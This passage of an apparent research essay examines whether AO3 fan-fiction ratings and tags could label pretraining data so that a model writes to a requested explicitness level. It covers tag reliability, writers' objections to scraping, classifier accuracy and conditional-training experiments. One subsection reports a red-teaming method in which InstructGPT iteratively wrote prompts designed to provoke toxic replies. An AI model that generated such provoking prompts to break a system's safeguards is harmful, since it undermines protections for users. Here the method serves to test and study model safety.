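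A training set could use either the writer's exact tags or the standard forms they are linked to. Standard forms would give a model many more examples of each label. "Slowburn" might appear on only a few hundred stories, too few to learn much from, but with standard forms those stories would be labelled "Slow Burn", along with thousands of others. But the standard form could lose part of the writer's meaning.

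Price tested whether the volunteers who standardize tags preserve what writers meant, using the tags that appeared alongside one romantic pairing, Rogue and Remy LeBeau from the X-Men comics. A program collected 8,182 tags in April 2016, and Price sorted them by hand into types, such as character, genre, warning or expression of feeling, before and after replacing synonyms with their standard forms. The mix of types hardly changed, so Price concluded that the volunteers mostly preserved the writers' meaning.

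Some links did lose information, however. Someone had linked "loroki", a romance between Loki and Storm, to the general tag "Marvel", which removes both the characters and the romance. Price found that such cases were a minority but not rare. A similar loss in a tag about sex would matter more to the proposal, for example if a tag for a graphic act became a synonym of "Romance". Price didn't look at explicitness separately.

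Price also reports that volunteers had processed 63% of the tags, but this figure is doubtful. Merging synonyms reduced the number of distinct tag names from 4,368 to 2,752, which is 63% of the original number. The figure therefore looks like the share of names that were left. If so, merging had eliminated about 37%, or 41% if the starting number was 4,638, as the paper says elsewhere. We can't work out from these counts how many tags the volunteers had looked at, because a tag that became a standard form would still be in the list.

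Nobody checks whether freeform tags are accurate, and the committee won't correct a wrong tag or add a missing one. A story tagged "Smut", a common fan term for explicit sex, very probably contains some, since the writer has little reason to pretend, but a story without the tag may contain just as much. Freeform tags are therefore better evidence of what is in a story than of what isn't, which is the reverse of ratings.

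### Tags also invite, joke and comment

The office romance is tagged "they only hold hands I promise", followed by "ok so chapter 9 happened". A human reader understands that the second tag cancels the first. If a program splits the list at the commas and shuffles it, the first tag still appears to rule out a sex scene, and the second has no clear meaning on its own.

Real headers contain many tags like these. Gursoy, Wickett and Feinberg (2018), in *Understanding tag functions in a moderated, user-generated metadata ecosystem*, collected the labels of 24,776 works, mostly from the fandoms of three video games, Mass Effect, Overwatch and The Legend of Zelda. For each game, they drew 250 works at random and read the tags until they stopped finding new kinds, after about 800 tags. They divided freeform tags into declarative ones, which plainly state a story's content or genre, and expressive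 ones, which are chattier and often address the reader.

| Fandom | Declarative tags | Expressive tags |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Effect | 93% | 7% |
| The Legend of Zelda | 84% | 16% |
| Overwatch | 77% | 23% |

The researchers wanted to identify the kinds of tags, not measure how common each kind is, and they warn that these percentages describe only their samples. The same kinds appeared in the samples for all three games, but expressive tags were about three times as common in the Overwatch sample as in the Mass Effect one. A developer who tested a tag-cleaning program on one fandom could easily misjudge how well it would work on another.

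Some joking tags carry useful information, which would be lost if every chatty tag were deleted to clean the data. One Overwatch writer used the tag "anyway no shipping to be found here", where "shipping" means writing characters into a romance. Readers can learn from it, as clearly as from any standard tag, that the story has no romance. Writers also use tags to qualify other tags. A Zelda writer listed "Alternate Universe – Zombies" and then added "sort of not really". Gursoy and colleagues conclude that readers have to interpret a list of tags as a whole, and a model would have to do the same. The simplest way to make this possible is to give the model the complete list in the writer's order. This would usually take little space, since works in the full collection had only about five freeform tags on average, though one had 123.

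The habit of commenting in tags comes partly from other sites. Price and Robinson (2021), in *Tag analysis as a tool for investigating information behaviour*, compared tags for the same X-Men pairing on AO3, the blogging site Tumblr and the craft marketplace Etsy. On Tumblr, fans used tags to comment on posts, express emotion and talk to each other. Gursoy and colleagues note that AO3's volunteers call the chattier tags on their own site "Tumblr-style". The contrast between the sites may not hold for other fans, because Price and Robinson's study covered one fandom at one moment in 2016 and one person decided what each tag meant.

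A site's design also affects how its stories are labelled. Gursoy and colleagues draw on a comparison of archives that Shannon Fay Johnson published in *Transformative Works and Cultures* in 2014. LiveJournal let fans type any tag, which produced inventive labels but made searching difficult. FanFiction.net used fixed menus, which were tidy but had no suitable entry for some stories. AO3 lets fans type any tag and has volunteers sort the tags. A model that learned only from AO3 would learn that site's tagging conventions, and its labels might not transfer well to stories from the other archives.

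Tags are still mainly for describing and finding stories. Price notes that fans can be very particular about the characters, pairings, genres and sexual preferences they want to read about, and that writers tag in detail to reach them. The same tag can therefore attract some readers and warn off others, and AO3 says this is also true of its ratings and warnings.

Unlike a toxicity label, a tag for explicit sex lets readers decide whether they want the material, and a fiction model would have to treat the tag the same way. The best match for a user's request would probably combine a rating, which sets the limit, with freeform tags for what the user wants. For example, a "General" rating with the tag "Slow Burn" would be a clear instruction, while an "Explicit" rating without any tags would only give broad permission.

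### Harms without a label of their own

The fans who founded AO3 chose its four warnings when they set up the archive. They wanted to cover the content that users most often asked to be warned about, while keeping the list short enough for volunteers to enforce fairly. Critics object that the list reflects the founders' norms, and that harms which troubled them less, most notably racism, have no compulsory label.

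In 2020 OTW promised to make its projects more welcoming to fans of colour and to combat racist harassment. In May 2023 fans ran a two-week campaign, End OTW Racism, because they believed OTW had not followed through. One case they cited was a story that contained anti-Indigenous slurs and that they described as an attack on fans of colour. The OTW board published another update on the 2020 commitment in December 2025, but the four archive warnings still don't include racism.

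AO3 says its volunteers couldn't fairly enforce warnings for more concepts. This is a reasonable concern, since people agree more readily on whether a character has died than on whether a portrayal is racist. But a model trained on these labels would have the same gap. A story full of slurs but without graphic sex or violence could carry a General rating and "No Archive Warnings Apply" without breaking any labelling rule, so a model that followed its labels perfectly would write some slurs even under the mildest settings. Developers don't share the volunteers' constraints and could add a label for racist content themselves, but they couldn't get it from the writers.

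### Whether writers agreed to this use

Writers label their stories for other fans, without payment, and many object to companies training models on either the stories or the labels. Companies have already done much of this. OTW found that stories from AO3 were in Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that many developers train on. As another clue, Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* describes a writing tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that could use the conventions of the "Omegaverse", an erotic setting found almost entirely in fan fiction.

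In December 2022 OTW added code to the site to ask Common Crawl not to collect it again. OTW's *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* calls this a request, and the code works only if the crawler complies. OTW also limits how fast anyone can download pages, with no exceptions for researchers or people building datasets. It has not tried to block all automated collection, or scraping, because that would also shut out search engines, academic studies and fans who back up stories. It also cannot withdraw copies that others already hold. It mainly advises worried writers to make their stories visible only to registered users.

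The largest known copy appeared in spring 2025, when a Hugging Face user called nyuuzyou posted about 12.6 million works from AO3, practically everything publicly accessible. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* describes each entry as containing the full text together with its rating, warnings and other labels. This is almost exactly the dataset the proposal calls for. nyuuzyou's announcement, *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Dataset*, advertised that the copy preserved the writers' own tags.

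The website PaperDemon drew attention to the dataset on 15 April. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* recounts that copyright complaints had led to its removal or suspension by 23 April, but nyuuzyou had already uploaded the material again. The Hugging Face page now carries a notice that access is disabled. A takedown achieves little once copies are in circulation, and any developer who used the data today would know that writers had objected.

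The petition *Make AO3 Hire Coders to Prevent AI Scraping of Stories* puts the objection bluntly: "We do not consent to having our work stolen as the price for posting". Under AO3's *Terms of Service*, writers keep ownership of their stories and give OTW a licence to copy and display them, which ends when they take a story down. Nobody else receives a licence. Users of the site also agree not to engage in "scraping Content in order to commercialize it", which AO3's FAQ says includes collecting material for commercial generative AI. The clause was still in force in the July 2026 version of AO3's *Terms of Service* (2024). A company that scraped labelled stories for a paid product would therefore be acting without the consent of the writers or the archive.

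The labels make the objection stronger. Writers add warnings as a favour to readers, and the proposal would turn this into free annotation work for a company. Writers could respond by tagging less or by hiding their stories from the public, and readers would lose out. Even if a writer deletes a story from AO3, a developer can't easily remove it from a model already trained on it.

One reply is that the stories are public, but that doesn't amount to permission. OTW concedes that people can use anything publicly available online for purposes its creator never intended, but this only describes what is possible. Some developers also argue that US law allows training on copyrighted text as fair use. As one commenter wrote under OTW's statement, fair use "is a legal position, not a moral one", so even if courts agreed with the developers, the question of what writers are owed would remain.

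The public-text argument is more persuasive for research. AO3 bans commercial use but generally allows scraping that doesn't break its other rules. A university group that pretrained small models on labelled stories, published the leakage rates and sold nothing might well stay within the terms. Fan researchers already follow stricter customs than the law requires. Price and Robinson's policy, for instance, was to email the operators of large sites before crawling them, so that the operators could refuse, and to obey each site's instructions to crawlers. Testing the proposal directly may therefore be easier to justify than building a product based on the results.

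Another answer is to ask the writers. OTW's legal committee has told the US Copyright Office that people should be able to opt out of having their work in training data. A commenter on the statement called this insufficient because many writers don't know that anyone is using their stories, and some have died. On that view, only an opt-in counts as consent.

An opt-in dataset would be much smaller, but it might still be useful. If writers agreed to include 1% of AO3's 17 million works, the dataset would have 170,000 works, more than the roughly 100,000 that susurofu used to train a small model. Assuming 10,000 words per work, it would contain 1.7 billion words. Developers pretrain on trillions of tokens, so this is very little, but it is perhaps enough to teach a model what the labels mean if other fiction carried them too. The writers who agreed would probably differ from those who refused,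 and nobody knows whether explicit stories would be over- or under-represented.

The remaining option is to copy the labelling scheme without using the stories. AO3 publishes its terms under a licence that lets anyone reuse them if they credit AO3, note any changes and don't suggest that it endorses the result. A developer could apply the five ratings and four warnings to novels it had licensed or to books that are out of copyright. This would meet nearly all of the writers' objections.

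It would also give up the archive's main attraction, which is that people who know each story from beginning to end have already labelled it. The *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, from a Hugging Face user called yrtsk, lists the labels of about 13 million works, but without the stories a model can't learn from it what sort of text belongs under each label. Somebody would have to label the new books. Paid readers would need more precise instructions than AO3's, which leave the line between Mature and Explicit to the writer's taste. A classifier would be far cheaper, but if its developers trained it on stories scraped from AO3, they would again be using the writers' work without asking.

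## How accurately the labels describe the text

The proposal can tolerate some wrong labels. How much harm they do depends on the share of mildly rated stories that contain an explicit scene, which nobody appears to have measured properly. The closest evidence is a small check by Qiao and Pope, who examined 20 stories under each rating when their program for predicting ratings performed badly. They judged that 15 of the 20 General stories were unsuitable for a general audience and that 2 of the 20 Teen stories belonged under Mature.

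Qiao and Pope counted 15 of the 20 stories as failures under a strict standard, objecting to illness, death, dating, slang and swearing. The example they print is a tearful farewell to a woman who is about to die. AO3 leaves the choice between General and Teen to the writer, so many of these stories may have broken no rule. The Teen result matters more, because a story that belongs under Mature may have crossed the boundary that AO3 enforces. But with 2 failures in a sample of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, and Qiao and Pope don't say whether either story contained a sex scene.

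A better check would be to read 300 randomly chosen Teen stories. If none contained an explicit scene, the share of all Teen stories that do would very probably be below 1%. At 8,000 words a story, the reading would take only about 160 hours.

### What programs can predict from the text

Most of the other evidence is indirect and comes from classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to predict the label of a new text. If a classifier can predict writers' labels from the stories alone, the labels must correspond to something in the text.

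Researchers usually report a classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged stories that carry the label, and recall is the share of labelled stories that the classifier flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

The archive warning for graphic violence does fairly well on this measure. *Trigger Warnings* draws on 7,866,512 works downloaded from AO3, of which 571,525 carried the warning. In its 2022 version, F1 ranged from 0.585 to 0.798 across four sets of stories. The 2023 version used samples of 10,000 stories with the warning and 10,000 marked "No Archive Warnings Apply", and scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.89.

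The best classifier was also the simplest. It checked which words and pairs of words a story contained and gave each a weight for or against violence. "Blood", "dead", "kill" and "screams" counted heavily for it, and "kiss" counted most heavily against. The warning therefore corresponds to the story's text, but the violent stories in the random sample were more than three times as long as the others, which may have helped the classifier.

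Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023) expanded the number of warnings from one to 36 in *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*. They took the warnings from guidelines at eight universities and matched AO3's freeform tags to them. They sorted the 2,000 most common tags by hand, which covered about half of all tag uses. For rarer tags, they used the links between tags that AO3's volunteers had already made. This method agreed with hand sorting about 95% of the time.

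The result was a dataset of 1.09 million works, each with at least one warning. The best classifier had an F1 of 0.52 when all its decisions counted equally, and 0.30 when all 36 categories did. The categories varied enormously:

| Category | What it covers | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | Graphic sex | 0.88 |
| Childbirth | Pregnancy and giving birth | 0.63 |
| Violence | Physical violence and destruction | 0.33 |
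| Other sexual content | Nudity, sex education and other non-graphic material | 0.25 |
| Racism | Racist language, segregation, xenophobia | 0.17 |
| Body-shaming | Discrimination over people's bodies | 0.00 |

The score for pornography is the most encouraging result for the proposal, but it is less impressive than it looks because about 56% of the works carried that label. A program that flagged every story would have scored 0.72. Writers also tag sex unusually thoroughly. Most other warnings depended on one tag, but a typical story in the pornography category had three, so one forgotten tag rarely changed its label.

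The score also doesn't measure how many untagged stories contain explicit sex, which is the figure that matters for leakage. Some of the classifier's apparent false alarms may be stories whose writers left out the tag. Reading a few hundred of them would be an easy way to check.

The low score for other sexual content is more worrying. A model that writes mild romance has to learn to tell non-graphic material from graphic material, and the classifiers could hardly recognise the non-graphic kind. However, the category covers varied content, so its score may reflect how the researchers grouped the tags more than how writers used them.

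### Why a low score is hard to interpret

In the study that used a random sample, a classifier that weighs words scored 0.86 on the archive warning for violence. The same kind of classifier scored only 0.30 on the violence category in the other study's larger dataset.

Part of this gap arises because half the stories in the random sample were violent, compared with about one in seven in the larger dataset. With a higher proportion of non-violent stories, more of the classifier's flags would be false positives. At the same error rates, only about half of its flags on the larger dataset would have been correct, and F1 would have fallen to about 0.64.

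The drop from 0.64 to 0.30 must have another explanation. One likely cause is that the larger dataset took its labels from freeform tags. Writers who have already selected AO3's violence warning have little reason to add a tag that repeats it, so some violent stories probably counted as non-violent. The category is also broader, ranging from slapping and vandalism to torture.

A score can be low because the classifier is weak, because writers apply the label inconsistently, or because the category is too vague for anyone to apply reliably. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need several people to read the same stories without seeing the labels. They could then compare the readers' judgments with each other and with the writers' labels.

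| Likely cause | Do readers agree with each other? | Do they agree with the writers? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak classifier | Yes | Yes | A better program, or one that reads the whole story |
| Inconsistent writers | Yes | No | Correct the labels or drop unreliable ones |
| Vague category | No | Sometimes | A sharper definition |

The causes can also occur together. Qiao and Pope got an F1 of at most 0.395 when they tried to predict the exact rating, and up to 0.685 when they only separated General from everything else. Scores improved with longer excerpts, so lack of text was part of the problem. Their hand check suggests that readers and writers also disagreed. But they don't report whether two readers would have agreed, so it's unclear whether the writers were careless or people understand "suitable for all ages" differently.

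Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) came closest to the full comparison in *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, but they used short passages. They searched fan fiction for words associated with eight warnings, such as "corpse" for death, and collected 4,135 five-sentence passages. Three people judged whether each passage needed the warning in question. All three said yes for only 9% of the passages and no for 54%, and they split on the rest. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.35.

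Some of this disagreement came from readers' different thresholds. One reader thought that 9% of the violence passages needed a warning, while the other two each thought that 25% did. The classifiers also missed more passages when readers disagreed. One type of classifier flagged 66% of the passages that all three readers had marked, but only 44% of those that two had marked. Current models would probably do better than the ones in this study, but no model can match every reader's judgment when the readers disagree.

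None of the eight warnings concerned sex. The readers had to imagine someone who had suffered through an event such as a death and decide whether that person would want a warning. Judging whether a passage describes a sexual act in detail, as the proposal would require, is easier, and people would probably agree on it more often.

Reader votes are an easier way to find vague categories. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* includes films for which visitors to the website Does the Dog Die? voted on warnings such as blood or gun violence. The researchers counted a warning as present if at least 75% of voters said yes, absent if at least 75% said no, and otherwise unclear. Only 4% of film-warning pairs with votes were unclear. Among the pairs where the warning wasn't clearly absent, 19% were unclear, so voters disagreed fairly often when a warning might apply.

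The same project's fan-fiction data, which covers 306,111 AO3 works, has no votes. Its labels come from the 36-category dataset, and the researchers assumed that a work without a given warning did not contain that content. This assumption is convenient for studying recommendations, but a developer who copied it would mislabel every work whose writer forgot a warning.

### Whole stories and single passages

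Writers label whole works, so even a correct rating is a poor guide to any particular page. This is a problem for a model, which writes passage by passage. Qiao and Pope gave each excerpt the rating of the story it came from, so a page about breakfast from an Explicit story counted as an example of explicit writing.

In a similar case, Bevendorff et al. (2023) held a competition to predict 32 warnings for AO3 stories, using a dataset of 341,246 works. Two of the six teams cut the stories into chunks, labelled each chunk with all of its story's warnings, and predicted a story's warnings by majority vote across its chunks. Their F1, averaged over the warnings, was about 0.23, while the two best teams, which combined information from several chunks before deciding, reached 0.35. The teams also differed in other ways, such as how they handled rare warnings, but a majority vote is bound to miss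 violence that appears in only one of a story's twelve chapters.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 stories are rated Teen and each is 100 passages long. Twenty are misrated, and 5% of the passages in each of those 20 are explicit. Then only 0.1% of all the passages are explicit (100 out of 100,000), but 2% of the stories contain at least one. A model that imitated these stories perfectly would reproduce both rates when asked for a Teen story.

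A less perfect model could do worse with the same data. The explicit passages are concentrated in 20 stories. If the model learned only their average frequency and scattered them at random, about 9.5% of its stories (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) would contain one. A model that had learned the concentration would put explicit passages in fewer stories, but more of them in each. One explicit passage would be evidence that the story was misrated, which could raise the chance that the next passage was explicit from 0.1% to at least 5%.

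Removing the 20 misrated stories would solve the problem, but finding them automatically is difficult. Suppose a classifier checks every passage and wrongly flags just 1% of the non-explicit ones. A correctly rated story of 100 passages then has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so the developer would have to discard or reread more than 600 correctly rated stories to catch the 20 misrated ones. Requiring several flagged passages in a row would reduce the false alarms but might miss short explicit scenes.

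Another option is to label individual passages, much as Korbak and colleagues scored individual sentences for toxicity. Each passage could have both the writer's rating for the whole story and a classifier's estimate of how explicit the passage is. The model could then learn explicit writing from explicit passages, without also learning that text labeled "Explicit" is usually not explicit. The classifier would make some errors, but people could check its estimate for a passage more easily than they could check a whole novel.

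Training software often cuts documents into pieces at arbitrary points, according to *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*. A rating at the top of a 20,000-word story may therefore appear only in the first piece, so the developer would have to repeat it at the start of every piece.

### Text that nobody has labelled

Even all 58 billion words of fan fiction in the collection behind the 36-category dataset would be a small part of a large model's training data. If only the fan fiction had labels, the model would still learn from large amounts of unlabelled erotica, medical advice and crime reporting, and the labels might have little influence outside fan fiction.

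A classifier could label the rest. LAION, an organisation that releases open datasets and models, described an early design in May 2023 in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*. LAION further trained an existing language model, FLAN-UL2, to read about 2,000 words of text and list labels for it. The labels are then placed before the text, ideally with a short synopsis, and another model is trained on the result. LAION prepared about two million such examples for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

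Labelling this much text takes a lot of computation, but other developers can reuse the results. LAION's description gives no error rate for the labels. LAION advises users to try the tagger on texts they know and see whether the labels match their expectations.

A developer could train such a tagger on AO3 stories with reliable labels and then run it on the rest of the pretraining data. Explicit text is rare in most other sources, so even a fairly accurate tagger could flag more mild documents than explicit ones. Suppose 1% of a million web documents are explicit, and the tagger flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It would flag 58,500 documents, of which only 9,000, or about 15%, would be explicit. The 1,000 explicit documents it missed would make up only about 0.1% of those labeled mild.

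Little explicit text would therefore end up under the mild label, but the explicit label would be a poor guide to whether text is explicit. A user who chose the explicit label to get a sex scene might get something closer to a leaflet about contraception. The false alarms would also remove frank but innocent writing from the mild label, where a model needs to see plenty of it to help, for example, a patient who asks about sex after a hip replacement.

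These mistakes would be common in fields where people have to write plainly about bodies and violence. Among the 36 categories, surgery and amputation fall under medical procedures, sex education under other sexual content, and terrorism under collective violence. On AO3, such a label marks something a reader might want to avoid in a story, but on a surgical textbook or a newspaper article it would only restate the subject. A court judgment in a rape case may describe sexual acts in detail without resembling erotica. Labelling it "Explicit" would be defensible if the label refers to content, but it would teach the model to associate legal prose with sex scenes.

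A tagger that has learned the vocabulary of fan fiction may also make the opposite error and overlook explicit material in an unfamiliar style. In the passage study by Wiegmann and colleagues, classifiers trained on passages found with one set of keywords were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on passages found with another set, even though all the passages were fan fiction. General-purpose language models given a written definition and examples mostly kept their accuracy, but they were also more likely to label a passage as needing a warning.

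Wiegmann and colleagues excluded stories without any warnings from the training data for the 36 categories. They caution that their models might work poorly on texts with nothing disturbing in them, which make up most of the web. They also doubt that the models would transfer to news articles or websites.

A larger and more recent test, of toxicity rather than sexual content, shows how badly a tagger can do outside fiction. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a model called Haiku, given the role of a careful content moderator, labelled 1,251,487 comments under news articles. It caught 65% of the comments that people had labelled toxic and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest, which implies that only about one in five of its flags agreed with the human labels. Other taggers, like the classifier that Gupta and colleagues used on ChatGPT conversations, mostly miss text they should flag, so a developer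 can't assume that the errors will all be of one kind.

A second label for the type of document, like the content-type field in *Step 3.5 Flash*, would prevent some of the confusion. The model could then learn to distinguish medical texts from erotica with the same sexual detail. The developer would still need people to check a random sample of each type of document, because a tagger that works well on short stories could be failing on court judgments without lowering its overall score. When the tagger is unsure, an "unknown" label would be safer than a mild one, for the same reason that "Not Rated" stories don't belong under General.

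## Teaching a model to write according to a label

The fourth premise, that a model can learn to write according to a label, has better experimental support than the others. Researchers have pretrained models on labelled text since at least 2019, and the labels have usually changed what the models wrote. However, none of those labels were story ratings.

### How conditional training works

Conditional training puts a label in front of each text and otherwise leaves pretraining almost unchanged. For the office romance, a developer could take the useful parts of the AO3 header and write them above the first chapter:

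*Rating: Mature. Tags: Slow Burn, Coworkers, Pining, they only hold hands I promise, ok so chapter 9 happened.*

The developer does the same for every other story, and the model then learns to predict each story with its header in view. In ordinary pretraining, the total penalty for a story, called the loss, is

loss = − Σ log P(token i | tokens before i)

where Σ means adding up over all the tokens in the story. In conditional training, the loss is

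loss = − Σ log P(token i | label, tokens before i)

When a user later asks for a story, the software starts the text with a header in the same format, and the model continues the text. After "Rating: General Audiences. Tags: Slow Burn, Coworkers", the model should write the kind of story that usually follows such a header.

The model learns to use the label because the label makes the text easier to predict, even though nothing in the second formula requires it to. Suppose that 7% of all romances move on to a sex scene at the point the office romance reaches in chapter nine, compared with 20% of Mature romances and 1% of General ones. For simplicity, treat this turn in the story as a single prediction, although a real model spreads it over many tokens. The office romance is rated Mature and does move on to a sex scene. A model that ignores the header gives this a probability of 7%, for a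 penalty of 2.7, while a model that uses the header gives it 20%, for a penalty of 1.6. In a General story where the two colleagues say goodnight instead, using the header cuts the penalty from 0.07 to 0.01. Training on either story therefore pushes the model towards using the header.

This pressure exists only where the label gives information that the earlier text doesn't. On the first page, the header may be the only sign of what is coming, but halfway through a sex scene it is hardly needed. Castillo and colleagues show that a label can reduce the average loss by at most the information it adds about the coming text, beyond what the earlier text already gives. A model therefore learns less from a vague label than from a specific one. "Mature" covers many stories that are mild almost throughout, so a model has less reason to use it than to use a tag such as "Smut".

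### Early control codes

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. Every sequence began with a control code that identified its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Changing the code could completely change how the model continued the same words. Given "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene with the code for a horror forum, and "is a tool and this one does the job well" with the code for reviews.

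Some codes could be combined. Adding a rating of 5.0 to the reviews code produced praise for a hair product, and a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. This is perhaps the closest early parallel to an AO3 header, because the people who wrote the reviews also chose the ratings.

The model could also follow labels it had never seen. It had learned from web pages with their addresses attached, so Keskar and colleagues invented addresses for a CNN article about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address was dated 2007, Obama and Cameron when it was dated 2014, and Trump and May when it was dated 2018. A model trained on AO3 headers might also follow a combination of rating and tags that no writer had used.

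These are selected examples, and Keskar and colleagues did not count how often the output failed to match its code. Most of the codes also changed the subject as well as the style, whereas a rating should not change the plot.

The same model can work backwards from a text to its likely label, using

P(label | text) ∝ P(text | label) × P(label)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Keskar and colleagues used this to find out which sources the model associated with a sentence. A developer could use it to look for misrated stories. If the text of a Teen story were much more probable under "Explicit", someone should reread it. But the method can be fragile. When Keskar and colleagues tried "Global warming is a lie", the model's list of likely sources changed depending on whether the sentence ended with a full stop.

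### The toxicity experiment

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence that labels can keep unwanted material out of a model's writing. They pretrained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens from 1.95 million documents. They split the documents into sentences and used a classifier called Detoxify to estimate the probability that each sentence was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Sentences below a cut-off, apparently 0.00056, got a special token for "good", and the rest got one for "bad". Even a sentence with an estimated one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic therefore counted as bad.

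The researchers gave the model only the "good" token, let it write 4,096 short texts, and scored them with the same classifier. The average toxicity was 0.0011, about a thirteenth of the 0.0141 for a model pretrained in the ordinary way. The score was still falling when training ended, so more data would probably have reduced it further.

These averages are not leakage rates, because an average of 0.0011 could mean that the classifier rated about one text in 900 as certainly toxic, or that it gave every text a very low score. Korbak and colleagues also looked at the worst outputs and found similarly large improvements. A more serious weakness is that the same classifier labelled the training sentences and scored the test. If it failed to recognise some kind of insult, the model could have learned that insult as "good" text, and the test would have missed it. A similar experiment on sex scenes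 might miss euphemisms in the same way, so people or a different classifier should check the results.

Training with labels did little harm to the model's abilities. The model trained this way was slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, and about as good at language tasks after further training. Its vocabulary was a little less varied, which would matter more for writing fiction than for keeping text polite.

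Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other methods, including filtering, which removed the most toxic documents and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal. Filtering was second best at reducing toxicity. They also compared the methods on two other problems, leaking personal information and writing code that breaks Python's style rules. Filtering led to the fewest style violations, but on both problems it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did.

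#### Labels from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the labels had to be present from the start of pretraining. They trained models without labels for the first 50% or 90% of pretraining, then added labels for the rest. Neither did as well as the model trained with labels throughout. On the personal-information problem, where lower scores are better, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels were used for the second half and 0.0023 when they were used for roughly the last tenth.

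This result supports putting labels in pretraining, although the comparison put the models that started on labels late at a disadvantage. Adding the two new tokens to a partly trained model made it noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, which is about a third of the shorter run. These models also saw fewer labelled sentences in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from seeing labels earlier or from seeing more of them. A developer with a fixed number of labelled stories, for example from writers who had opted in, would still not know when in training to use them.

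#### Prompts designed to provoke abuse

In a further test, the researchers used InstructGPT, an older OpenAI language model, to try to provoke toxic replies from the trained models. InstructGPT wrote unfinished sentences that were likely to end offensively. Each round, the researchers picked four of these prompts, favouring those that had drawn the most toxic replies, and asked InstructGPT for more like them. After ten rounds, the model trained with labels was still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity score had risen every round and showed no clear sign of levelling off. The most effective prompts against each model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the labelled one.

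Most of these prompts were insults, and someone who types an insult can expect a rude reply, so the test is mainly evidence about manipulation. It also shows that starting every reply under the "good" label made toxic text less likely but not impossible.

#### How far the result carries over to fiction

The models were tiny by current standards. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a model with 196 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many. The test outputs were also short, at 10 to 128 tokens. The longest were roughly 100 words, so every text ended well before the second page, where the office romance goes wrong.

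The largest difference is that Korbak and colleagues only needed the "good" label to work, whereas a fiction model has to write well under both of its labels. A strict cut-off like theirs would make that harder. It put many harmless sentences under "bad", which doesn't matter if nobody uses that label. If a developer labelled stories the same way, many that contain nothing more than kissing would be labelled "explicit".

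Google also reported using labels, in the form of control tokens, to reduce toxicity in its PaLM 2 model. But according to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open collection of pretraining text, Google gave too little detail about the method for outsiders to assess it.

### Web addresses and topics as labels

Later experiments used larger models and, in some cases, labels that took no work to produce. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) describe a method called MeCo, which puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" above each document for the first 90% of training. The line is left out for the last 10% so that the model also works without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, a modest gain over the 55.7% averaged by an ordinary model trained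 on the same number of tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third.

In a more relevant experiment, the researchers set the address themselves. They repeated the toxicity test of Korbak and colleagues with en.wikipedia.org at the start of each text, and the model's toxicity was several times lower than that of an ordinary model given no label. The address also made the ordinary model less toxic, presumably because web addresses appear in ordinary text, but the effect was smaller.

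The labels therefore still worked after the model had spent the last tenth of its training without them. This is encouraging because post-training dialogues don't normally have archive headers. But Gao and colleagues did not study post-training, which changes a model's behaviour much more deliberately than a little extra web text does.

Reducing insults with a Wikipedia address is also easier than controlling explicitness with a rating, because the address changes the subject, format and tone together. Encyclopedia articles contain few insults, so a model imitating them would write few, whether or not it had learned anything about politeness. A General rating would have to change only how explicit the story is.

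#### Labels that steer without speeding up learning

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared three kinds of label on a 1.5-billion-parameter model: full web addresses, scores for educational quality, and pairs of topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". Only the addresses made the model learn faster. With them, it needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. But the topic and format labels were good for steering what the model wrote, so a label can help control a model's output even if it doesn't speed up learning.

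Simply setting the label had little effect on the quality of the output. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to mark short continuations out of ten for qualities such as coherence and relevance:

| Prompts about | No label | Topic and format label | Same label, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
| History | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 |

To amplify a label, the software asks the model for two predictions at every step, one with the label and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

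P(next token) ∝ P(next token | no label) × [P(next token | label) / P(next token | no label)]^γ

At γ = 1, this is the ordinary prediction with the label, and higher values strengthen the label's influence. In the romance example, the chance of a sex scene was 7% overall and 1% under the General rating. Amplification with γ = 1.5, the value used in the table, would reduce the 1% to about 0.4%, and γ = 2 would reduce it to about 0.14%. This would lower leakage without retraining the model, although it roughly doubles the computation per token.

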